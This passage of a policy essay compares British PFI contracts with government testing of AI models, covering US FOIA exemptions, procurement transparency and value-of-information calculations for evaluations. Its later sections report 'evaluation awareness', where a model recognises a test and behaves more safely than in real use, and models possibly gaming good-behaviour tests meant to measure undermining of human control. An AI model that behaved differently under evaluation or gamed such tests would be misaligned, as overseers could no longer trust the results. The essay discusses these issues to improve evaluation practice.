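**Exemption 1** protects properly classified national security information. Officials wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy had argued in advance that the executive order calls for only the benchmarking to be classified, and that officials had apparently shared an unclassified framework with private companies. This argument is reasonable but may fail, because officials can classify a document without a specific instruction from the president, the framework may describe the classified tests, and American judges usually defer to the government on national security.

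**Exemption 3** protects information that another law requires or allows officials to withhold. Here officials relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share cyber threat information with the government and each other. Information about a newly discovered flaw would count as threat information, but a list of approved customers or a description of a review process would not obviously count.

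Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. It is the closest American equivalent to the commercial confidentiality that public bodies claimed in PFI. Until 2019, courts generally asked whether releasing information that a company had to supply would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court then dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government on an assurance of privacy.

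The government claimed this exemption only for the 28 messages. It said that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted for national security purposes. A customer list is a conventional commercial secret. If an AI company's list included a bank that was about to replace its security software, a rival who saw the list could approach the bank before the company closed the sale.

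But the messages also record a government decision. The companies may have supplied the names, but officials themselves decided which of those named could have early access to a powerful model. Officials could protect the customers and still release the number of partners, their industries or the reasons for approving them. They replied that no part of any record in the 46 pages could be separated and released. The Scottish commissioner questioned NHS Lothian about this kind of claim section by section, and the board could not answer well.

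Commercial confidentiality therefore covers most of the withheld pages but not the seven-page framework. The government withholds the framework on the basis of national security, the information-sharing law and its own internal privileges, so a company's consent to publication would not be enough to release it.

**Exemption 5** protects internal government documents that would normally be privileged in a lawsuit. The government cited the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The claim is strong for the draft executive order, which officials wrote before the president had decided anything and which included discussions with government lawyers. It looks weaker for the framework, because the exemption is meant for documents that stay inside the government and officials had already presented the framework's contents to companies. The privilege for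 deliberation also generally protects the discussion before a decision, not the resulting policy. The privilege for presidential communications is broader, though, and can cover a final document.

An American agency also doesn't have to weigh the public interest in disclosure before using these exemptions, whereas British officials must do so when withholding information to protect commercial interests. But the agency can withhold information only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release.

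Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The government replied twelve weeks after the request, which is fast by American standards. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, even a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average in 2025. Few requesters have lawyers ready to sue after three weeks.

### What the law on joint research protects

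CAISI's work with Scale AI comes under a different rule because it is governed by a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The Stevenson-Wydler Act prohibits the government from disclosing confidential commercial information that it gets from a CRADA partner. It also lets a laboratory withhold information produced by the joint work for up to five years, if that information would have been confidential had it come from the partner.

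Five years is a very long time to withhold a finding about an AI model, though it is a sensible period for a new industrial process, which a company may need time to patent and bring to market. If the centre and a partner found a serious weakness in a model in October 2026, they might be able to withhold the details until October 2031, when hardly anyone would still be using that model.

The Act protects information, though, and doesn't make a whole agreement secret. The clauses on who may publish and who owns the test are not automatically confidential commercial information. NIST has announced another CRADA, with the non-profit OpenMined, so it evidently doesn't consider the existence of such agreements secret. The first developer agreements were memoranda of understanding, not CRADAs, so officials who wanted to withhold them would probably have to rely on the ordinary exemptions.

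### Britain and the European Union

Britain is more open about its general arrangements with developers. The government published the memoranda of understanding it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but they are short, non-binding statements of shared aims. They contain little about what AISI's testers may do with an unreleased model or who can stop the testers from publishing their findings.

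Contracts with suppliers are subject to stricter disclosure rules. Since February 2025, the Procurement Act 2023 has required public bodies to publish notices giving the supplier and value of most of the larger contracts they award. They must normally publish the contract itself if it is worth more than £5 million. They can withhold information to protect national security, but can withhold sensitive commercial information only if there is an overriding public interest in doing so.

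Suppose AISI pays a firm £400,000 to write chemistry questions. The public should normally be able to find the firm's name and the price, but would have to request the contract itself under the Freedom of Information Act. Some research contracts fall outside the procurement rules.

These duties apply when the government buys something. The Procurement Act doesn't require anyone to announce an agreement under which a developer lets AISI test a model for free, though such an agreement may be far more important than the £400,000 contract. The transparency rules developed over decades of public contracting, including PFI, mostly cover agreements that involve payment, and the most important AI evaluation agreements may not involve any.

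The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has bought outside help through open tenders. In 2025 the European Commission advertised contracts worth up to €9.08 million for technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots covering risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Anyone could see the subjects and the maximum budget before the Commission awarded the contracts, and EU procurement rules normally require it to publish the winners' names and the contracts' values afterwards.

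The EU's AI Act requires the Commission and the experts who work for it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Even after an open tender, the public may therefore know exactly how much an evaluation cost without learning its results.

### More or less secret than PFI

The table compares the two American systems with a typical PFI contract.

| Item | CAISSI's agreements with developers | White House framework | PFI contract |
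|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public | Public |
| Parties | Public | Companies not officially named | Public |
| Text | Not public | Not public | Often withheld or redacted; standard wording public |
| Price | No fee announced | No fee announced | Total payments public; margins often secret |
| Scope | General subjects public | Hacking abilities; threshold classified | Public in outline |
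| What is tested or built | Few models named | Models not officially named | In plain sight |
| Methods | Public for some Chinese models | Classified | Service standards in the contract |
| Results | Two full reports on American models | Not public | Users could judge the service; investors' returns often secret |
| Follow-up | Occasional statements by developers | Not public | Reports by the NAO and MPs |

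AI evaluation is less secretive than PFI about money, mainly because there is less to hide. The American systems are more secretive in most other respects. A patient in Norwich couldn't read Octagon's financial model but could see that the hospital had opened and whether its wards were clean. When the government tests an AI model, the main thing the public gets for its money is the finding, which few people outside the government and the developer ever see.

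The White House's seven-page framework, the nearest American equivalent to PFI's standard contract, is also secret. The Treasury hid many details of individual PFI deals, but it published the standard contract, so a citizen could read the rules on late completion or early termination. CAISI's agreements fall between the framework and the standard contract in openness, because the signatories are public and the centre has published detailed methods for some tests. British supplier contracts are probably more open than PFI contracts were in the 1990s.

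Critics of secrecy predicted that agencies would withhold whole agreements and rely on firms' views of what is sensitive. The October refusal fits the first prediction well but the second only partly, since much of it rested on national security. It also came early compared with PFI. Britain's Freedom of Information Act didn't take full effect until 2005, some thirteen years after the first PFI deals, and until then nobody could use it to make the Norfolk and Norwich trust list the documents it was withholding. Protect Democracy got such a list three months after the framework was finished, and can now ask a judge to review it.

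## Whether anyone could verify value for money in PFI

Even if Protect Democracy wins its case, or someone obtains a whole AI testing agreement as May Docherty obtained the Edinburgh hospital contract, the papers may not show whether the public got a good deal. PFI is a fair test of this because the NAO could read the contracts and cost records all along. It still couldn't tell Parliament whether PFI was value for money, mainly because of how officials compared the options and which records they failed to keep.

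### How the public sector comparator worked

The National Audit Office's *Review of the VFM assessment process for PFI* (2013) describes the test that officials applied before signing. For a hospital, it went roughly as follows:

1. Officials listed what the government would pay each year to build, maintain and run the hospital itself.
2. They listed the unitary charges it would pay each year under PFI.
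3. They discounted both lists to present values, because a payment due in 20 years is less of a burden than the same payment today.
4. They added to the public option an allowance for risks that the PFI price already covered, such as construction overruns, and another for the tax that the project company would pay.
5. They compared the two totals.

If the government pays C_t in year t, and the yearly discount rate is r, the present value of all the payments is

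PV = Σ C_t / (1 + r)^t.

A team priced the risks by estimating the probability and cost of each one, multiplying the two, and adding up the results. A 40% chance of a £10 million overrun would add £4 million to the estimated cost of the public option.

In an invented example, a hospital has a 25-year contract, with all prices excluding inflation. The public option costs 100 now and 5 a year, while the PFI option costs nothing now and 12.5 a year. The present value of equal annual payments over n years is one payment multiplied by (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r, where r is the discount rate. Over 25 years, this multiplier is 12.78 at a rate of 6% and 16.48 at 3.5%.

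| Discount rate | Public option | PFI option | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100 + 5 × 12.78 = 163.9 | 12.5 × 12.78 = 159.8 | PFI, by 4.1 |
| 3.5% | 100 + 5 × 16.48 = 182.4 | 12.5 × 16.48 = 206.0 | Public, by 23.6 |

Both rows describe the same hospital and the same contract. PFI saves the government 100 now and costs it an extra 7.5 a year, which is like borrowing at about 5.6% above inflation. PFI looks cheap only if officials use a discount rate higher than that.

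In 2003 the Treasury cut its discount rate from 6% above inflation to 3.5%. The invented hospital would have passed the test in 2002 with nothing added for risk. After the change, officials who wanted the PFI deal would have had to add about 24 for risk to the cost of the public option, nearly a quarter of the construction cost.

The Treasury also introduced a formal allowance for "optimism bias", the tendency of project teams to underestimate costs. Martin Blaiklock, in written evidence to the Treasury Committee, said the Treasury did this to counterbalance the lower rate. The change also had a respectable reason, which was that the Treasury wanted the discount rate to reflect mainly how much people prefer benefits now to later, and to count each project's own risks in its costs. But a deal like the invented one now depended on the risk allowance, so officials needed good evidence for the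 allowance.

### Where the risk figures came from

The allowance for risk was often just large enough to make PFI cheaper than the public option. A York resident told the Treasury Committee that the business case for a schools project had put PFI at £11.1 million and the public option at £10.3 million. The project's backers then added £1.4 million of estimated risk to the public option, which made PFI £0.6 million cheaper.

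The Audit Commission, which then audited local public bodies, reported in 2003 that 9 of the 11 PFI school schemes it examined had relied on a risk adjustment to show better value than the public option. The adjustments were larger on average where the public option had been much cheaper than PFI before adjustment. This could be legitimate if the lowest public estimates also left out the most risk, but it would also be expected if teams chose adjustments to make PFI look better.

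In one case that the NAO reviewed, a department told a local body that its project would receive funding only if the comparison showed PFI was cheaper, although the Treasury's guidance said not to use the comparison as a pass-or-fail test.

PFI's calculated advantage over the public option was sometimes very small. The National Audit Office's *Private Finance Projects* (2009) gives a PFI price of £746.1 million for the Ministry of Defence's headquarters, compared with an average estimate of £746.2 million for the public option. The estimates for the public option ranged from roughly £660 million to £840 million, so there was an even chance that PFI would cost more. For the Royal Liverpool hospital, the calculated advantage of PFI was 0.03%. It depended on £50,000 of outside income that the trust expected only under PFI, and on investors accepting a 13% return when they might have wanted 14%.

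Simple mistakes could be much larger than these margins. The comparator for a hospital in Dartford contained £12 million of errors. The NAO warned that people checking a model were more likely to find errors when correcting them favoured the result they wanted.

Better data on past projects could have constrained the risk estimates. In 2004 the Treasury told departments to record how far conventional projects overran on time and cost. Six years later, none of the departments behind the projects in the 2013 review was doing this systematically. Instead, project teams and their consultants estimated the chance and cost of each risk in workshops, drawing on experience. The NAO thought this method reasonable in principle, but it left outsiders with little to check. Officials had said that they lacked comparable conventional projects, but the NAO disagreed because no sector had relied on PFI alone.

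### What happened when the auditors reworked the sums

The 2013 review covered six projects approved in 2010. Five went ahead under PFI, half of all the PFI deals approved that year. The auditors took the Treasury's standard spreadsheet for each project and recalculated the result in up to three other ways. The table gives the saving from PFI in millions of pounds of present value, so a minus sign means PFI was more expensive.

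| Project | Treasury's spreadsheet | Public option financed by borrowing | Discount rate of 4.5% | Advisers' detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Cumberland Hospital | −9.2 | −23.1 | −35.0 | n/a |
| Royal Liverpool Hospital (average of two versions) | 0.3 | −41.0 | −64.3 | n/a |
| Stoke housing | 3.8 | −7.0 | −10.9 | n/a |
| Isle of Wight highways | 69.6 | 48.0 | 66.6 | −5.1 |
| Mersey Gateway | −17.6 | −106.3 | −175.1 | −149.0 |
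| West Yorkshire Police | 8.7 | −7.9 | −0.1 | −11.6 |

The Treasury's spreadsheet showed PFI as more expensive for two of the six projects, and it was more expensive for five once the auditors allowed for government borrowing. The Mersey Gateway team chose PFI despite the spreadsheet because it expected revenue that the spreadsheet left out. The last column uses more accurate figures, from models that advisers had built to predict and challenge bids. PFI was more expensive in all three projects that had such a model. Part of the difference was tax. The spreadsheet credited the Mersey Gateway PFI deal with £62.4 million of corporation tax, while the advisers expected £16.7 million.

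The 4.5% rate was close to what the government then paid to borrow for 25 years. Both this rate and the 6.09% in the Treasury's spreadsheet include inflation. The 6.09% is the 3.5% rate combined with 2.5% inflation. Without inflation, the 4.5% rate is about 2%, and at that rate the invented hospital would cost 46 more under PFI.

The Treasury rejected the first two recalculations. A hospital trust can't decide how much the government borrows, so the Treasury saw the trust's real choice as between PFI and its existing capital budget. That comparison makes sense for a trust manager, but taxpayers would want to know whether PFI cost them more than government borrowing. The NAO complained that many people wrongly thought the spreadsheet made this second comparison. The United States and Germany do make it.

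Both sides of this dispute could see the same files, and they disagreed about method. If the Treasury had published the spreadsheets, outsiders could have joined the argument, but more documents would not have settled it.

The Treasury withdrew the spreadsheet in December 2012 and promised a new one, but decided in 2014 not to publish it. The Department for Education had its own model built rather than keep waiting.

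### What the auditors could say about PFI as a whole

A comparison made before signing is only a forecast, and for years the auditors' work also relied partly on forecasting. The National Audit Office's *Examining the value for money of deals under the Private Finance Initiative* (1999) explains that auditors examined deals soon after signing, so they had to judge how contracts lasting decades would turn out.

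By 2009 the NAO had looked at more than 100 projects. It judged that a fifth had clearly failed to achieve value for money, usually because officials had run the tender or managed the contract badly. But it hadn't chosen the projects as a representative sample, and it couldn't say how many of the others were good value.

Two years later the NAO found "no clear data" to show whether PFI had been better or worse value than other methods, according to Local Government Lawyer's *NAO urges consideration of alternatives after warning PFI may no longer suitable*. In 2018 the NAO reported that the Treasury had still not collected data on how projects turned out that could be used to quantify PFI's benefits. The Treasury and its infrastructure agency replied that conventional projects had the same problem.

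The 2009 paper explains how this happened. Central government rarely gathered figures on projects that councils paid for. Departments seldom collected PFI costs in one place, and hardly ever updated them after a contract changed. They rarely tracked what conventionally built schools and hospitals spent on services after opening, and different programmes recorded costs differently. Much of the missing evidence was therefore about buildings built without PFI, so no PFI contract would have contained it.

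In 2018 MPs asked the government to evaluate its operating PFI projects. In 2021 the infrastructure agency told them it could draw no meaningful conclusions from its data, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Government’s use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025). The committee found that nobody had yet carried out a comprehensive evaluation. It also heard that 37% of the government's major projects had no evaluation plan, so the problem extends beyond private finance.

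The auditors made more progress on the narrower question of whether the public was paying a fair price for services such as catering and cleaning. Many PFI contracts let the parties test these prices every few years, either by benchmarking, in which the project company compares its costs with the market, or by market testing, in which it invites new bids. The National Audit Office's *Benchmarking and market testing the ongoing services component of PFI projects* (2007) examined the first nine projects to finish a test.

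Five of the nine early price tests demonstrated value for money. Two of these were for telecommunications deals, whose prices fell by 19% and 37%, and three were for building projects. In the other four, for three hospitals and a school, prices rose and the auditors couldn't tell whether the public had got a good deal. So "about half" describes how often these nine tests worked, not how much of PFI was value for money.

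Auditors could still compare PFI prices with market prices. In 2018 the National Audit Office noted weaknesses in this method. The project company supplied the benchmarking data, which gave it a conflict of interest, and nobody monitored the results centrally.

### What the 40% figure refers to

The NAO's 2018 report put the forecast cost of one group of schools 40% higher under PF2 than with public finance. People often quote this figure as the extra cost of PFI in general. The NAO added up the cash that the government expected to pay over the life of the contract, and compared it with what the same schools would cost if the government borrowed at 2.5%. It did not discount either total. It presented the gap as the amount that private finance would have to make up through other benefits.

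Adding up payments without discounting them can make almost any long loan look expensive. Payments for the invented hospital total 312.5 under PFI, 39% more than the 225 under the public option, yet PFI was cheaper at a 6% discount rate. The auditors' comparison was fairer than this one because it included interest in the cost of the public option.

Another popular figure, 70%, comes from an analysis for the Treasury Committee in 2011. An adviser discounted the forecast payments to investors in the Royal Liverpool hospital at 4.2%, roughly the government's borrowing rate. The payments came to £421 million, about 70% more than the £246 million the investors were putting in. Neither amount includes the cost of maintaining the hospital, so the gap would be a smaller share of the whole bill. The analysis also used the high financing costs that followed the 2008 crisis.

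Neither percentage applies to PFI as a whole, but both show how large the other benefits of those particular deals would have had to be to offer value for money. Nobody could establish whether the deals produced such benefits.

### The same gap in Ontario

Ontario gives some idea of what would have happened if Britain had published more. Infrastructure Ontario, the provincial agency that runs the PPP programme, publishes value-for-money reports on its projects. *Value for Money and Risk in Public–Private Partnerships* (Siemiatycki and Farooqi, 2012) examined 28 Ontario projects worth more than C$7 billion. Before any allowance for risk, the PPPs cost an average of 16% more than conventional procurement would have. They looked cheaper only after the agency added the cost of the risks that the public would carry under conventional procurement, and outsiders had no data to check those costs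 against.

Ontario's Auditor General could ask Infrastructure Ontario for more information. Her 2014 annual report covered 74 projects for which the agency had judged PPPs better value. The agency estimated that tangible costs such as construction, financing and legal fees were nearly C$8 billion higher under PPPs, mainly because private finance was more expensive. It still found PPPs cheaper overall because it estimated that the risk of late and over-budget projects would cost about five times as much if the public sector managed the projects.

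If the risks under public management were five times those under the PPPs, they would have to be worth about C$10 billion for the PPPs to break even. The Auditor General found no empirical data behind the key assumptions used to price these risks. Infrastructure Ontario had relied on the professional judgement and experience of its outside advisers, much as British project teams had relied on workshops.

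Those advisers may have been right that public projects would overrun badly. But the researchers working from public documents and an auditor with legal powers ended up with the same unsupported estimate. The auditor's greater access did let it establish that the supporting data were missing.

### On time, on budget and well maintained

PFI's defenders think its critics focus on financing costs and ignore what the public got in return. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) reports a finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that PPP projects are "usually delivered on-time and on-budget". The same sentence says that the OECD found no evidence of higher-quality infrastructure in advanced economies that used private finance. AIIP's *The Facts about Public Private Partnerships and PFI*, a defence of the model by an investors' association, quotes the first finding as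 the NAO's own.

British evidence also supports the claim. In an NAO sample of PFI projects from 2003 to 2008, 69% finished within a month of the due date and 65% were delivered at the contracted price. Most price rises followed changes the public client asked for. Five of the eight departments that answered a later survey question thought PFI gave them more certainty about construction costs.

However, a project that finishes on budget can still cost more than one that overruns. A project delivered at its contract price of £124 million costs £9 million more than one contracted at £100 million that runs 15% over budget. The Treasury Committee cited research published by the European Investment Bank that found contract prices for PPP roads were 24% higher than for conventional ones. The researchers attributed most of the difference to later overruns on the conventional roads, so the final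 costs were probably similar. On this evidence, PFI made road costs more predictable but not much lower.

PFI projects also took a long time to reach the contract that set the deadline. Tendering for hospitals took more than three years on average, according to a 2007 study. A government can get much of the same certainty by paying for a building itself under a fixed-price contract.

Some PFI contracts did transfer risk to the private sector. The construction company John Laing lost £68 million on new buildings for the National Physical Laboratory. The NAO concluded that the contract had protected taxpayers from the wasted construction costs, though the government didn't get the laboratories it wanted. Risk transfer failed with the London Underground contractor Metronet. Its lenders had a public guarantee on 95% of their money, and its failure cost taxpayers between £170 million and £410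 million. A comparator with no allowance for risk would have undervalued the laboratory contract, and one with a large allowance would have greatly overvalued Metronet's.

The best argument for PFI is probably that it protects maintenance. Public bodies tend to cut maintenance when money is short, even if repairs cost more later, and a PFI contract makes such cuts difficult. In 2015-16, the NHS's backlog of critical repairs grew by more than half, to £2.3 billion, while the Treasury let the NHS move more than £1 billion from capital budgets to day-to-day spending.

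But a government could protect maintenance budgets without private finance. The London borough of Lewisham set money aside to keep its other schools up to the standard of its PFI ones. The NAO found in 2013 that departments hadn't collected evidence on how much of the extra maintenance prevented costly decay and how much was cosmetic or otherwise unnecessary. Without that evidence, they couldn't tell whether a higher maintenance bill meant a better building or poor value for money.

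Surveyors can inspect the buildings when the contracts expire, which will provide a partial test of value for money. Half of the 665 contracts still running in 2025 will end within a decade. The Public Accounts Committee was already worried about the condition of some PFI schools. It found that the government had expected project companies to monitor and report on their own performance, but they rarely did.

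### Hidden information and information nobody collected

Two separate failures prevented people from judging whether PFI gave value for money. The first was that some parties withheld information they already had. Consort withheld its financial projections for the Edinburgh hospital, and the managers of the Vancouver rail line withheld their comparator. Publishing such documents fixes this problem at once.

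In the second case, nobody had the information, so a freedom of information request for the average overrun on conventional hospitals would have failed even if officials had been willing to answer it.

| Question | Who knew the answer | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| What did investors expect to earn? | The project company, and often the public body | Publishing the financial model |
| What was the risk allowance based on? | The project team and its advisers | Publishing their workings, which would have shown how little data they had |
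| How far do similar public projects overrun? | Nobody, in any systematic way | Recording the forecast and final cost of every project |
| Does PFI maintenance pay for itself? | Nobody | Tracking the condition and upkeep of both kinds of building for decades |

Publication fixes only the first failure. It can embarrass officials into starting to collect data, as the second row suggests, but it can't supply records that nobody made. No one can find out how much repairs to hundreds of public buildings cost in the 2000s if their owners didn't keep separate accounts.

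In *Lessons for public infrastructure investment using private finance*, published in March 2025, NAO head Gareth Davies called for a "transparent approach" to assessing private finance. The full report also calls for comparable evaluations of publicly and privately financed projects. The Public Accounts Committee later recommended a public database of privately financed projects, including business cases and investors' forecast returns. The database would reveal much that is now hidden, but to make the comparison, someone would still have to collect the same figures for projects that the government paid for itself.

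The Department for Education had begun to do this for schools by 2018. Its early data covered similar buildings from a single programme, some privately financed and some not, and the source of the money had made little or no difference to construction costs. The department expected the full comparison to take many years.

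## Why an evaluation cannot be valued like a PFI contract

The Department for Education can compare privately and publicly financed schools because both kinds provide classrooms that pupils will use for decades. Similarly, a PFI hospital treats patients whether or not anyone reads its contract. When a government tests an AI model, it gets a finding, which, however accurate, is useful only if somebody acts differently because of it. For example, the developer might delay the release, or a bank might repair its network before criminals get the model.

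### The value of information

The value of information is how much a test improves the expected outcome of a decision, before subtracting the cost of the test. Let L(a) be the loss from taking action a, such as releasing a model or holding it back, and let r be the test's result. The test is worth

V = min_a E[L(a)] − E_r[min_a E[L(a) | r]].

The first term is the expected loss if the decision-maker chooses the best action without the test. The second is the expected loss if they see the result before choosing, averaged over the possible results.

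In an invented example, a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cost £1,000 million. Holding it back avoids that harm but costs £150 million in lost sales and delayed benefits to users. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected cost of 10% × £1,000 million = £100 million. That is less than £150 million, so a sensible decision-maker releases it.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

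| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Of the 170 flagged models, 47% really are flawed. Releasing one would cost 471 on average, so it is better to hold it back for 150. Only 20 of the 830 models that pass are flawed, so releasing one of those costs 24 on average. The expected loss per model is now

0.17 × 150 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 45.5.

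It was 100 without the test, so the test is worth 54.5. More than half of the warnings are false alarms, but they do little harm compared with what the other warnings prevent. A perfect test would be worth 85.

These figures hold only if the developer acts on every warning. If it acts on only half of them, chosen at random, the expected loss rises to 72.75 and the test is worth about 27, even though the evaluator has done the same work for the same fee.

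### What the price leaves out

The evaluator's fee mostly reflects staff time and computing. The value of the test depends on how bad the harm would be, what a delay costs and what the decision-maker already knew. Changing one assumption at a time in the example shows how much these matter:

| Assumption changed | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5 |
| Holding the model back costs 500 | 0 |
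| Holding the model back costs 50 | 21.5 |
| The developer has already run an equally good test | About 1.5 |

If holding back a model costs 500, the developer should release even a flagged model, so the test result can't affect the decision. If it costs 50, the developer should hold back any untested model. The test is then valuable only because a clean result lets the developer release a model it would otherwise have held back.

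The last row is the most awkward for outside evaluators. Holding a model back is worthwhile once the chance of a flaw exceeds 15%. If one test passes a model and an equally good one flags it, the chance of a flaw is about 16.5%, so a second opinion barely affects the decision. This assumes that the developer tests honestly and acts on the results, and that the two tests look for the same flaws but make independent errors. An outside evaluator adds much more when it looks for dangers the developer ignored, or when nobody can rely on the developer's tests.

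The developer also bears most of the cost of a delay, while much of the harm from a flawed model would fall on other people. A developer that considered only its own losses would hold back a flagged model only if it expected to bear at least 32% of the harm (150 ÷ 471). A test that would be worth 54.5 to the public if the developer heeded it could therefore achieve nothing, because the developer might release the model anyway.

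An evaluation's findings can help people who have no control over a model's release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Commons debate in June 2026 in which a minister said that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before launch. The government then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on precautions, mainly because of the risks from Mythos. A company that strengthened its defences as a result benefited from the test even if Anthropic changed nothing. To value that benefit, officials would need to know which companies took the advice and what attacks they avoided.

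An evaluation would be easier to value if it informed a purchase. NIST lists a memorandum under which its testing centre helps the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying, to evaluate AI during procurement. If a test led the agency to reject a model, officials could at least record the price and performance of the alternative they bought.

### What a clean result is worth

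An evaluator who reports that a model showed no dangerous abilities may have run an excellent test or a nearly useless one. The table shows how much the test's quality matters in the original example, assuming every test wrongly flags 10% of sound models.

| Share of flaws caught | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 54.5 |
| 40% | 6.9% | 20.5 |
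| 20% | 9.0% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 0 |

The chance of a flaw was 10% before any test, so the developer learns nothing from a clean result on the weakest test. With these costs, the result of a test that catches less than about 16% of flaws isn't worth acting on.

The share of flaws that an evaluator catches depends partly on access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide this into access to the model, information about it, and time. They argue that outside evaluators often get too little of all three, so they miss some dangerous abilities and overestimate others.

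An evaluator with no special access has to test the public version, in which safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. Limits on the number of queries may also make the results statistically weak. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every hundred attempts. An evaluator who makes 50 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing one, and with 500 attempts that chance falls below 1%. If the evaluator can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, random variation affects the results less.

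Other kinds of access help with other problems. Reading the model's written reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing or underperforming. An evaluator who can see the activity inside the model can attack its safeguards more effectively than one who can only send prompts. Information about the developer's own tests can show which dangers nobody has checked for.

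Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. In an early account of its methods, AISI said that automated tests took a few days but had low accuracy and gave little confidence that they had revealed the full extent of a model's abilities. Using full teams of expert attackers, or running trials with human participants, could take several weeks.

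AISI's plan was to run the quick tests first and start the slower ones only if the results looked worrying or surprising. This saves effort, but flaws that the quick tests miss never reach the slower, better tests. If the quick tests catch 60% of flaws and the slower tests catch 90% of those they receive, together they catch 54%. AISI treated the reliability of the quick tests as an open question.

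A longer test takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. If each week of waiting costs 5 in the example, four extra weeks cost 20, and the evaluator would have to catch another 24% of all flaws to justify them. That is a good reason to vary the evaluator's access with the stakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that simple querying may be enough for a minor update, but that full access to the model's internals might be suitable when the release decision depends on the result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms.

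The safeguards on the tested version also affect what a clean result means. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outside evaluators mainly tested models with their safeguards in place. A clean result could then mean either that the model was harmless or that it was dangerous but its filters had worked. The difference matters once someone gets around the filters. Developers have since given American government testers versions with fewer safeguards, which reduces this problem for them. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the American centre, Apollo and METR among the evaluators without enough time and access for rigorous testing.

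Sending more prompts does not fix every weakness in an evaluation. Apollo Research (2026) warns of "evaluation awareness", meaning that a model can recognise a test and behave more safely than it would in real use. If a model misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, 500 artificial prompts may reveal no more than 50. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to the model's internals. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from that access, but its argument is sound, because more prompts of the same kind would have the same flaw.

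Current tests for the danger that people lose control of an AI system catch an unknown share of problems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests. A partial remedy would be to plant flaws in models and count how many the evaluators find, though planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones.

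Readers also need to know how the evaluator set up the test. OpenAI points out that a model's performance on longer tasks depends on the software around it, which controls its tools, memory and recovery from mistakes. It wants evaluation reports to specify what claim the test was designed to support. "The model failed to break into this network in ten attempts with these tools" is a much narrower claim than "the model can't break into networks". Even the companies' own reports can leave out such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined what three of the most detailed reports included and omitted about chemical and biological tests.

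### How findings age

A hospital built under a PFI contract is still standing in the contract's twentieth year, and an inspection report from the year before is still mostly right. An evaluation applies to one version of a model, which its developer may replace within months. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports with their dates and the models they cover. METR published evaluations of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, with less than four months between reports.

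A model can also change while keeping its name. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. Suppose the model in the example passes its test, which leaves a 2.4% chance of a flaw, and each later update has a 5% chance of introducing a new one. After two updates the chance of a flaw is 12%, higher than it was before the test. After three it is 16%, enough to justify holding the model back if the developer were deciding again whether to release it.

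A finding can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. The AI Security Institute listed discoveries by other people among its reasons to retest a model, along with new tools and further training. If a researcher publishes a new way around safeguards, a clean result from the day before may no longer hold. Discounting can't account for this loss, because a finding doesn't lose value at a steady annual rate.

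A test can stay useful longer than its results. An agency that has paid for good chemistry questions can use them on next year's models, as long as the questions stay secret and don't become too easy. Part of an evaluation budget is therefore an investment in reusable questions, and it would be unfair to charge that part entirely to the first model tested. Evaluators can also learn more from old results if they can still use the old models. Charnock and colleagues want developers to keep superseded versions available so that other evaluators can repeat the tests.

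### Whether developers act on the findings

If a test is worth only half as much when developers heed half its warnings, then the share they heed matters. The best available evidence on that share comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

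The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings. Each came from empirical testing, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

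Under their definition, a company responded to a finding only if it described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed that measure to the finding. OpenAI's announcement that it had fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after government testers reported them could qualify. A company that fixed the same flaws without saying so would count as not having responded.

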